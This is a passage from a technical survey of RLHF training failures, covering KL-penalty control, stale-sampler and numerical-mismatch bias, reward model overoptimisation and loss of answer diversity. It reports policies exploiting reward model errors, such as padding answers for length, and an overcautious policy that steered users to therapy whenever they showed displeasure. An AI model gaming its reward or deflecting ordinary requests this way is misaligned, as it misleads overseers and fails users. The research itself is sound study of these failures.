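$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their experiments, and the measured KL divergence is 12. The divergence is 50% above the target, but the formula caps the error at 0.2, so $\beta$ grows by 2% in that step. It would grow by the same 2% if the divergence were 800 nats. If the divergence stays above 9.6 nats, $\beta$ doubles in 35 steps and is about 2.7 times its original value after 50.

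This speed is sensible for the controller's purpose, which was to make runs comparable. Each measurement comes from a limited sample, so a controller that reacted strongly to every one would make $\beta$ fluctuate. The style tasks used 2 million answers in batches of 1,024, so if $\beta$ changes once per batch, 50 steps are less than 3% of the run. The same speed is less suited to sudden jumps, because a policy can collapse within a few updates and the controller raises $\beta$ by only about 10% in five steps.

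The deduction grows as soon as the KL divergence does, even though its weight doesn't adjust immediately. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a jump from 8 to 200 nats raises the average deduction from 0.8 to 20. The larger deduction should push the policy back, but by then the batch may contain few good answers to reinforce, and the critic has never had to predict such a low score. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) lists unlimited KL penalties, combined with extreme rewards, among the causes of incoherent output.

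In simulated robots, a brief disturbance during training can make a policy collapse permanently. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate during training on HalfCheetah, a running task. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, remained stable. The result may not transfer to a language model trained with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

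### Stale answers and a feedback loop

Large systems often write answers and train at the same time, so the sampler, the copy of the policy that writes the answers, lags a few updates behind. *Humanline* (2025) calls this arrangement typical in RLHF. The sampler and the trainer also usually run on different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for identical weights. Li and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running the trainer's software on the sampler's weights. Each token's log-ratio is then exactly the sum of a policy lag and a numerical discrepancy.

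Either one can bias training. When the policy learns from answers it has just generated, an advantage that is the same for every possible next token has no effect on average, because the updates for the different tokens cancel out. They no longer cancel when the tokens are sampled from another distribution. After an opening that usually leads to a good answer, the remaining update moves the policy towards that distribution, but after a mistake it moves the policy away, widening the gap between them.

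To compare remedies, Li and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. One sampler had up-to-date weights but stored them as 8-bit numbers, which creates a numerical discrepancy. Another used the usual precision but kept the initial weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training on fresh, accurate samples. Training with the faulty samplers gave the following results.

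| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO's clip, measured from the trainer just before each batch | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance ratios, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring, which subtracts the leftover push | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratios with centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The clip failed with the stale sampler because it limited how far the policy moved on each batch, but not how far it moved from the sampler's weights, which had generated the answers. Training without the clip also ended at 0%. When Li and colleagues measured the clip from the sampler's weights instead, in a method that also used centring, the model reached 31.7%.

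The numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token, while the policy lag grew about a hundredfold. The lag grew through a feedback loop in which each update increases the lag, which then biases the next update and increases the lag further. A constant bias would add extra movement in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. A loop should also add a term that grows with the square of that product, and this term was positive in all six of the researchers' fits. The runs were short and the models small, but this is more direct evidence of a feedback loop than a graph of a failing run.

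Importance ratios break the loop only while they stay close to 1. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the ratios varied so much at step 11 that the effective sample size fell below half the number of tokens in the batch. The policy began to diverge from normal training at the same step. By step 30, its KL divergence from a normally trained model was 152 times the typical divergence between two normal runs.

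### The text after an unlikely token

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced the damage to particular parts of the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and verifiable rewards, taking 1,024 updates on each large set of answers instead of the usual four or so. With the normal clip range, more and more tokens fell outside the range and accuracy plateaued early. With a clip range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

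Before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens in below-average answers dropped sharply. Training had repeatedly made the same answers less likely. Some tokens had become less than about a ten-thousandth as likely as when the sampler wrote them. Removing the text that followed these tokens from training prevented the collapse, even with the tokens themselves left in, while removing only the tokens did not prevent it.

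This happens because GRPO's importance ratio for each token leaves out the tokens before it. Suppose one token in a bad answer now has a ratio of 0.0001 and the next has a ratio of 0.9. The first token barely affects training, because its tiny ratio scales down its gradient. The second gets a weight of 0.9, even though the current policy would almost never write the text leading up to it. Including the first token's ratio would reduce that weight to 0.00009, so GRPO overweights the second token by a factor of 10,000. Clipping doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the token's own ratio, and 0.9 is within the allowed range.

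To fix this, Tian and colleagues skip any below-average answer that contains such an unlikely token. With that rule and the wide clip range, runs with only four rounds of answer-writing matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time on average. Old answers can therefore be safe to learn from if the trainer discards the parts the policy has moved away from.

### Good answers that become less likely

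In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the policy also moved away from good answers. The models used a search tool to answer factual questions and were trained with GRPO, using a reward for correct final answers. Between steps 60 and 120 of one run, the reward rose while the probability the policy gave to correct answers slowly fell. After step 120, that probability fell steeply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

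To check that the updates were responsible, Deng and colleagues took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from different stages of training. For each question, they applied one GRPO update, measured how the likelihood of the correct answers changed, and reset the model. At checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, the update made correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions in the sample.

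Part of the reason is that GRPO penalises good searches when they appear in wrong answers. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and by step 140, about 60% of wrong answers opened with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. Unlikely text also produces larger gradients. The gradient on a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to one minus the token's probability, which is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for one with probability 0.1. Wrong answers therefore produce larger gradients as the policy assigns lower probabilities to the tokens it writes.

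Penalising any fall in the likelihood of an answer's text stabilised training. The penalty applied only to the tokens responsible for the fall, and it raised average scores by 45% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% on a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with ordinary GRPO. PPO is comparatively stable in the same setting, which is relevant because most early RLHF used PPO.

### Rounding errors

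Computers round the numbers they store, and bfloat16, the usual format for training language models, rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, an older format of the same size. In exchange, bfloat16 can represent much larger and smaller numbers, which is useful when training a model from scratch.

Haque and colleagues saw updates grow out of control at the start of PPO runs on models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In models with under 200 million, importance ratios passed a million during the first few updates. The researchers attribute this to subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities in bfloat16. But even for a very unlikely token, with a log-probability around −10, bfloat16 values are only 1/16 apart. Rounding two such values can change the ratio by about 6%, whereas a ratio of a million would require an error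 of nearly 14 nats. The rest of the error must come from elsewhere, perhaps from errors that build up inside the network.

Their runs ended stably after they switched to 32-bit numbers, skipped groups of answers with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights whenever a value became infinite or undefined. Because they combined these measures, the result doesn't show how much the higher precision alone contributed. The ratio also compares the policy with the supervised fine-tuned model instead of the sampling policy, so a high value later in a run could reflect real learning. If the paper's figure is right, their adaptive penalty had a target of 6 nats per token, compared with a third of a nat per token for Ziegler (8 nats for 24 tokens), so it can have done little to hold the policy back.

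### When two programs disagree

Rounding errors do more harm when one program generates the answers and another trains the model on them. The order of additions affects how a computer rounds a sum, and a program built for fast generation adds numbers in a different order from one built for training, so the two can compute different probabilities for the same answer. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this mismatch to the bfloat16 number format in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They report that switching to FP16 virtually eliminated it and made training more stable across several algorithms and model families.

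*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest test of whether the mismatch causes collapse. It compares two training runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics. One run generated answers with vLLM, a popular program, and the other with a purpose-built program whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. Both runs made only one update per batch, so the answers always came from the current model. With vLLM, the reward reached 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching program, it rose to 0.753.

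Clipping could not have fixed this. In a common set-up, the trainer calculates both probabilities in the importance ratio, so the ratio never includes the error from the other program. In GRPO runs with this set-up on Qwen3-1.7B, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps and later to almost zero. When the researchers put vLLM's probabilities into the ratio, the reward still fell to about 0.4. With the matching program, the reward stayed near 0.93.

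Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different sub-networks in the training and inference programs. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that these disagreements greatly increase the number of extreme errors. Weighting every token by the exact mismatch ratio would remove the token-level bias but let a few tokens dominate the update, so they cap the ratio, more tightly for tokens that the model is sure of. The cap gave the best average score on five mathematics tests for all three models they tried.

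*LongCat-Next* (2026) often traced a collapse to a few tokens, or even a single one. The sampler might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer 0.01, while their probabilities for the other tokens differed by around 0.001. In a 1,000-token answer, that one token would raise the average difference only from 0.0010 to 0.0014, so the paper filters on each token's difference instead of the average.

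Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch is constant. Li and colleagues found that it was. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it grows along with gradient noise during training, and addresses it by lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer. Li's runs lasted only 40 steps and used models that had not collapsed, so they don't rule out later growth.

Researchers also don't agree on which metric to watch. In the GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the trainer's calculated KL divergence between the current and older policy stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward fell. Answer length, the warning sign in *Beyond Precision*, stayed nearly constant before the search agents collapsed. The useful warning for those agents was a rise in entropy, the spread of the policy's probabilities over possible next tokens.

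### Relevance to human feedback

Among the language-model experiments since 2025 described here, only those by Haque and colleagues used a learned reward model; the others used verifiable rewards. No people ranked the reward model's training data. The researchers made the "rejected" answers by cutting texts short, shuffling their sentences or swapping in text from another example.

Several of the mechanisms don't depend on where the reward comes from. Token ratios compound the same way whoever judged the answer, and neither rounding errors nor mismatches between programs involve the reward. It is less certain how much harm these mechanisms do in RLHF. Token ratios can compound less over answers of a few dozen tokens than over long chains of reasoning.

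RLHF also usually keeps the KL penalty. Many verifiable-reward runs omit it, including all those compared in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026). The penalty can stabilize training when answers are stale. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics was stable with the standard RLHF penalty, which subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, but unstable with no penalty.

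Adding the same log-ratio directly to the training loss did not make training stable. With fresh answers, the term's gradient averages to zero because of the cancellation described earlier. With stale answers, the term pushes the policy away from the sampler, so it can worsen the divergence it is meant to prevent.

The search agents' problem could be worse with human feedback if training uses GRPO. A reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so GRPO would lower the probability of some answers even when every answer in the group is good, including the text they share with the others. Deng's experiments did not test this case.

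## Overoptimisation: reward rises while quality falls

A run can avoid both reward collapse and policy divergence and still end with a worse model than it had halfway through. The reward climbs steadily and the text stays fluent, but after improving at first, the answers get worse because more and more of the reward comes from the reward model's mistakes.

### How training finds the mistakes

The reward model learns from comparisons of answers written by the starting model or one much like it, so its scores are most reliable for answers of that kind. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards other answers that the reward model scores highly. If two kinds of answer are equally good but the reward model overrates one, training makes that kind more common.

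Choosing answers by their reward model score favours those the model overrates, even if its errors are random. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good answers and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the top-scoring answer will look about 1.6 points better than it is. This does no harm, because the answers are equally good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a more general case, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy reward, so it lags behind but never falls.

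The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. Answer length is a simple example. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then starts writing answers longer than any in the comparisons. At some point the extra length stops helping the reader, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where trained policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

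The paper also gives examples of the answers a weak reward model chose from increasingly large sets. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, which had a higher gold score (0.55) than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, so the rise and fall in gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

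### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth of the pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

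The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except those that tested the penalty. Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights.

The set-up gives exact gold scores at every point, which no study with human labellers can match. However, the gold model is a network of the same family as the proxies, so both may miss flaws that people would notice. The set-up also leaves out cases in which labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

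For PPO, the gold reward followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model, and the scale puts the starting model's reward at 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.)

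*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gives a simple justification for the square root. For small changes to a policy, doubling the change roughly doubles the effect on the reward but quadruples the KL divergence. The reward should therefore grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence at first, and it did in the paper's runs.

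The peak follows from setting the slope to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gold reward peaks at $\beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$ and falls back to zero, the starting model's level, when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, then $d_{\text{peak}}$ is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gold reward returns to zero at a KL divergence of $e^5$, or about 148 nats.

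| KL divergence (nats) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0.00 | −0.84 |

The curve is broad near its peak, so a practitioner doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Stopping at half or double the best KL divergence loses less than a tenth of the gain. Under the formula, the whole gain is lost at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the coefficients. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore return to its starting quality after about 2,700.

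Gao and colleagues chose the formula empirically, after trying several others on their data. It can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tested the formula for best-of-n sampling, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, more strictly. They chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

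### What moves the peak

A larger proxy reward model greatly reduces overoptimisation. In the PPO runs, $\alpha$ was the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a small reduction has a large effect on the peak. In the illustration, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

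More comparisons help too, if they are new. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over 8,000 was much better.

A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes in 2022, though, and they warned that the pattern may break once models can actively manipulate the reward model.

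Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the policy was free to move far from the reference model, it often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

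The same formula fitted these results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The hump therefore appears in both settings, but there is less evidence for the formula's logarithm.

The simplest account of the mechanism doesn't easily explain this. A DPO policy learns from a fixed set of answers and never receives scores for new ones, so it can't drift towards answers that a reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to the objective, which leaves much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. They also found that the smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest did so much less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods. That seems to conflict with the finding that policy size matters little. But in DPO one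 network defines both the policy and the implied reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, which may be why it overoptimises less.

### Two halves of a dataset

In practice, there is no gold model to score answers against. Bai and colleagues used a simple substitute, based on the split between training and test data in machine learning. They divided their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored the policies' answers with both.

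The two reward models' scores agreed closely at the start of training. With a 52-billion-parameter reward model, they continued to agree until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the second model did. The policy had not adapted to the second model's particular errors because that model had taken no part in training. Smaller reward models were less robust. The scores eventually diverged for all seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

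A growing gap between the two scores is thus a warning sign, and watching for it needs no new labels. The gap does not prove overoptimisation as defined above, because the second score may still be rising, only more slowly than the first, and quality may be rising with it. Each reward model was also trained on only half of the comparisons, so one trained on all of them would probably remain reliable for longer.

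The test can also fail in the other direction, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, because the two reward models may make the same mistakes. Both halves of the data came from the same labellers judging answers by the same models. If the labellers favoured confident prose, both reward models would learn to score it highly, and a policy that became more and more confident would score equally well on both. The gap can therefore reveal errors caused by limited data, but not a bias in the data.

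Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from a training run and saw far smaller improvements than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from a change of task rather than from the policy exploiting the reward model's errors. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it.

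An earlier stage of the same project produced a plainer case. Bai and colleagues trained their assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and many of the policies began to recommend therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers compared the policy's scores with those of the answers in their comparison data. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. The policy had overoptimised harmlessness and underoptimised helpfulness, which the average of the two scores would not have shown. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

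### Plain PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model

When Zheng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO, they saw "pattern collapse", in which the reward rose and the answers grew longer without getting better. Their set-up was fairly typical for 2023. They fine-tuned the policy, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, on a million instructions, then applied reinforcement learning using 20,000 prompts that tested helpfulness and 8,000 that tested harmlessness.

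The paper suggests monitoring the shape of the reward distribution as well as length, perplexity and KL divergence. Scores on a set of held-out prompts kept the same distribution while training was healthy, but developed a long tail after the collapse. An average can hide this change. If 5% of answers gained 6 points from a trick and the rest stayed the same, the mean would rise by only 0.3, which looks like ordinary progress. Zheng and colleagues add that some kinds of prompt reach their limit before others, so the best checkpoint probably comes before the collapse becomes visible.

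Tracking response length and perplexity catches different failures from the split-data test. These two measures could expose a bias that both halves of a dataset share, such as a preference for long answers. They would be less useful against a policy that exploited an error in the reward model without changing its style. Neither method measures quality directly, and a run can trigger the warning signs for good reasons, since some answers should get longer.

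### Does the KL penalty help?

The three groups disagree about whether a penalty for moving too far from the answers the reward model was trained on prevents overoptimisation. It should if moving too far from those answers is the cause.

Zheng and colleagues regard the KL penalty as critical. They tested several remedies on plain PPO, and only two gave lasting stability. One was the KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, which they recommend. The other was an entropy bonus, but it was so sensitive that a 10% change in one of its settings made training fail. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation had no effect, and changing the range of PPO's own clip made little difference. Clipping the rewards or the advantages steadied training for a time, but the warning signs kept slowly rising, which suggested that the collapse was only delayed.

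Bai and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. The arithmetic bears them out. The KL divergence in their runs was usually below 100 nats, so the deduction was less than 0.1 points. On their reward model's scale, a difference of 0.1 between two equally good answers would shift the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. At Zheng's weight the same 100 nats would cost 5 points, enough to outweigh almost any difference in quality. (The comparison is rough, because the two reward models need not use the same scale.)

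Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the starting model. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same regardless of the penalty's strength. A strong penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which had the same effect as stopping the run early.

These findings answer different questions, and the first and the last are compatible. On the illustrative curve, quality peaks at 20 nats. A run without a penalty continues past that point and by 148 nats has lost all the quality it gained, while a run with a well-chosen penalty reaches 20 nats and stays there. Zheng's group in effect plotted quality against training steps, which shows one run getting worse and the other holding steady, and so makes the penalty look essential. If quality is plotted against KL divergence instead, both runs lie on the same curve and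 the penalty appears to have no benefit. Zheng's group asked whether training could continue for a long time without going wrong, while Gao's group asked whether the penalty gives higher quality at the same KL divergence.

Bai's group measured neither. They based their remark on the small size of the deduction, but other features of their runs may have served the same purpose as the penalty. They capped answers at 128 tokens, and at 32 in the split-data experiments, which left the policy little room for padding. Their main models had 52 billion parameters, and they report that smaller ones were harder to stabilise and that they had to cut some runs short. A tiny penalty that was enough for them might not have been enough for a 7-billion-parameter model allowed to write longer answers.

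Some disagreement remains about the KL penalty. At the same KL divergence, Gao's runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward than those without it, but no higher gold reward. A team that chose its final model by proxy score would therefore be more misled with the penalty. The researchers could not explain why PPO's built-in restraint on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. They also warn that the result may be especially sensitive to the training settings. They studied gold reward at a given KL divergence, so their experiment provides little evidence about the penalty's other use, which is to stop a run from diverging.

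On this evidence, the KL penalty is a convenient way to limit overoptimisation, because no one has to watch for the right moment to stop training. But its weight has to suit the reward model, and finding that weight requires the same measurements of quality as stopping by hand. When Zheng and colleagues varied the weight, a looser penalty gave higher rewards but moved the model further from the original, and they could not tell from the rewards alone which setting was best.

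### How far the data can take a policy

How far a policy can usefully move from its starting point should depend on how much the reward model has learned, and so on the number of comparisons it was trained on. Gao's group found no simple formula for this relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model.

In their model there is a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer a candidate with probability $p$. People have compared $M$ pairs of answers. The starting policy picks a candidate without knowing anything about the rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed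 a budget of $K$ nats. Its average gain is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the brackets.

The first limits what a policy can gain by moving $K$ nats. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Under the old policy $R$ is just a normal draw, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

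$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same square root of the KL divergence appears in the earlier experiments.

The second part limits what a policy can learn from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of any other answer is still $\mu$. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best candidate among the compared answers, and there are at most $2pM$ such candidates on average. Even if the policy knew their rewards exactly, the best it could do is pick the highest, and the highest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. Allowing one extra option for prompts where no compared answer is useful changes $2pM$ to $1+2pM$.

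The limit grows very slowly with the data. If $p$ is 1, so that every answer is a candidate for every prompt, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 9.9 with 10,000 comparisons and 12.2 with 100,000. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 2.3 nats, and raise the ceiling on the gain by 11%, from $4.45\sigma$ to $4.94\sigma$. A smaller $p$ lowers the limit for both dataset sizes, but the difference stays at about 2.3 nats as long as $pM$ is large.

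Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers reveals their full ranking, and picking the best one available gives a gain within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when $K$ and $M$ are large. The same holds when the labels are noisy. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

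The theorem doesn't cover that risk, because it only sets an upper limit on the gain. In the model, a policy that maximised the expected reward given the comparisons would level off once it had used all the information in them, so limited data explains why the gains stop. A reward network trained on the same comparisons also gives confident scores to answers unlike any it has seen. Gold reward falls only when those scores are wrong and the policy follows them.

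The values 9.9 and 12.2 nats are also not sensible targets for a PPO run. Gao's experiments showed that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, since many of its changes to the policy don't affect the reward. Bai's policies moved by tens of nats. The slow growth with $M$ is the part of the result most likely to carry over to PPO.

The paper's experiments test that growth. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold labels, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward it could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight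 line in $M$.

A curve in $\log M$, however, explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the predicted curve (95.4% against 95.1%). For the two larger proxies, the square root's advantage is clearer but still small. The data show that returns to labelling diminish sharply, but they don't establish the exact formula. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs each, so a larger $M$ always meant a wider range of prompts too.

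The researchers ran these tests without training any policy by reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing answers to imitate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. With 8,192 answers, best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats from the original model. Every answer came from that model, so the proxies never scored the strange text that a long PPO run can produce, where their errors would be worst.

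The theorem also assumes that people choose which pairs to compare in advance, without information about the rewards or future prompts. The proof relies on this when it treats the compared answers as ordinary draws from the pool. Answers from a policy that earlier feedback has improved are better than ordinary draws, so the limit as proved no longer applies. Bai and colleagues collected some of their data this way, from policies they updated about once a week. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

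## Loss of variety in the model's answers

A policy that has lost variety may write answers that are each as good as before but nearly all the same, whereas an overoptimised policy writes worse answers. Asked ten times for a short story, a policy that has lost variety might produce ten competent stories about a lighthouse keeper. A reader who saw only one would have no reason to complain, and a reward model would rate each highly because it scores one answer at a time. In runs like this, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the reward improves, the KL divergence levels off and individual answers score well. Detecting the loss requires comparing many answers with one another, which most RLHF training loops don't do.

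### Entropy

The standard measure of variety is entropy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always gives the same answer. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. If one answer has 97% of the probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.17 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is 4 for the equal probabilities and about 1.2 for the unequal ones.

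Training logs usually show the entropy of the next token, because nobody can list every answer a language model might write. That figure can mislead, because a model may vary its wording while repeating the same story. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after the training that follows pretraining. On story prompts, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the average difference in meaning between two stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

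### How one good answer crowds out another

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the narrowing with a policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Each answer has a logit $z_i$, and its probability is $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Training raises the expected reward $J = \sum_k \pi_k R_k$ by following its gradient. Raising $z_i$ slightly changes every probability at the rate $\pi_k(\mathbf{1}[k=i] - \pi_i)$, where the bracketed indicator is 1 if $k$ is $i$ and 0 otherwise. Therefore

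$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k R_k\,\pi_k\,(\mathbf{1}[k=i] - \pi_i) = \pi_i\,(R_i - J)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the answer's advantage. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the policy learns only from answers it generates, and it generates common ones more often.

Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.4. The expected reward is 0.6. The commoner good answer gets a push of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the rarer one 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, although they are equally good. Two quantities stay constant if training continues in very small steps, namely the sum of the three logits and the difference between $e^{-z}$ for the two good answers. They determine the whole path:

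| Bad answer | Commoner good answer | Rarer good answer | Ratio of the good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8.1 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 23 to 1 |

Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable for any policy that maximises expected reward, whatever the algorithm. Every mixture of the two good answers earns exactly 1, so the objective doesn't favour either answer. The narrowing comes from taking gradient steps on the logits. An update that multiplied each answer's probability by a factor depending only on its reward would keep the ratio at 2 to 1. The gradient steps also shrink as the bad answer disappears, and they would be zero if all the answers were equally good. The example also gives each answer its own logit, which a real language model does not.

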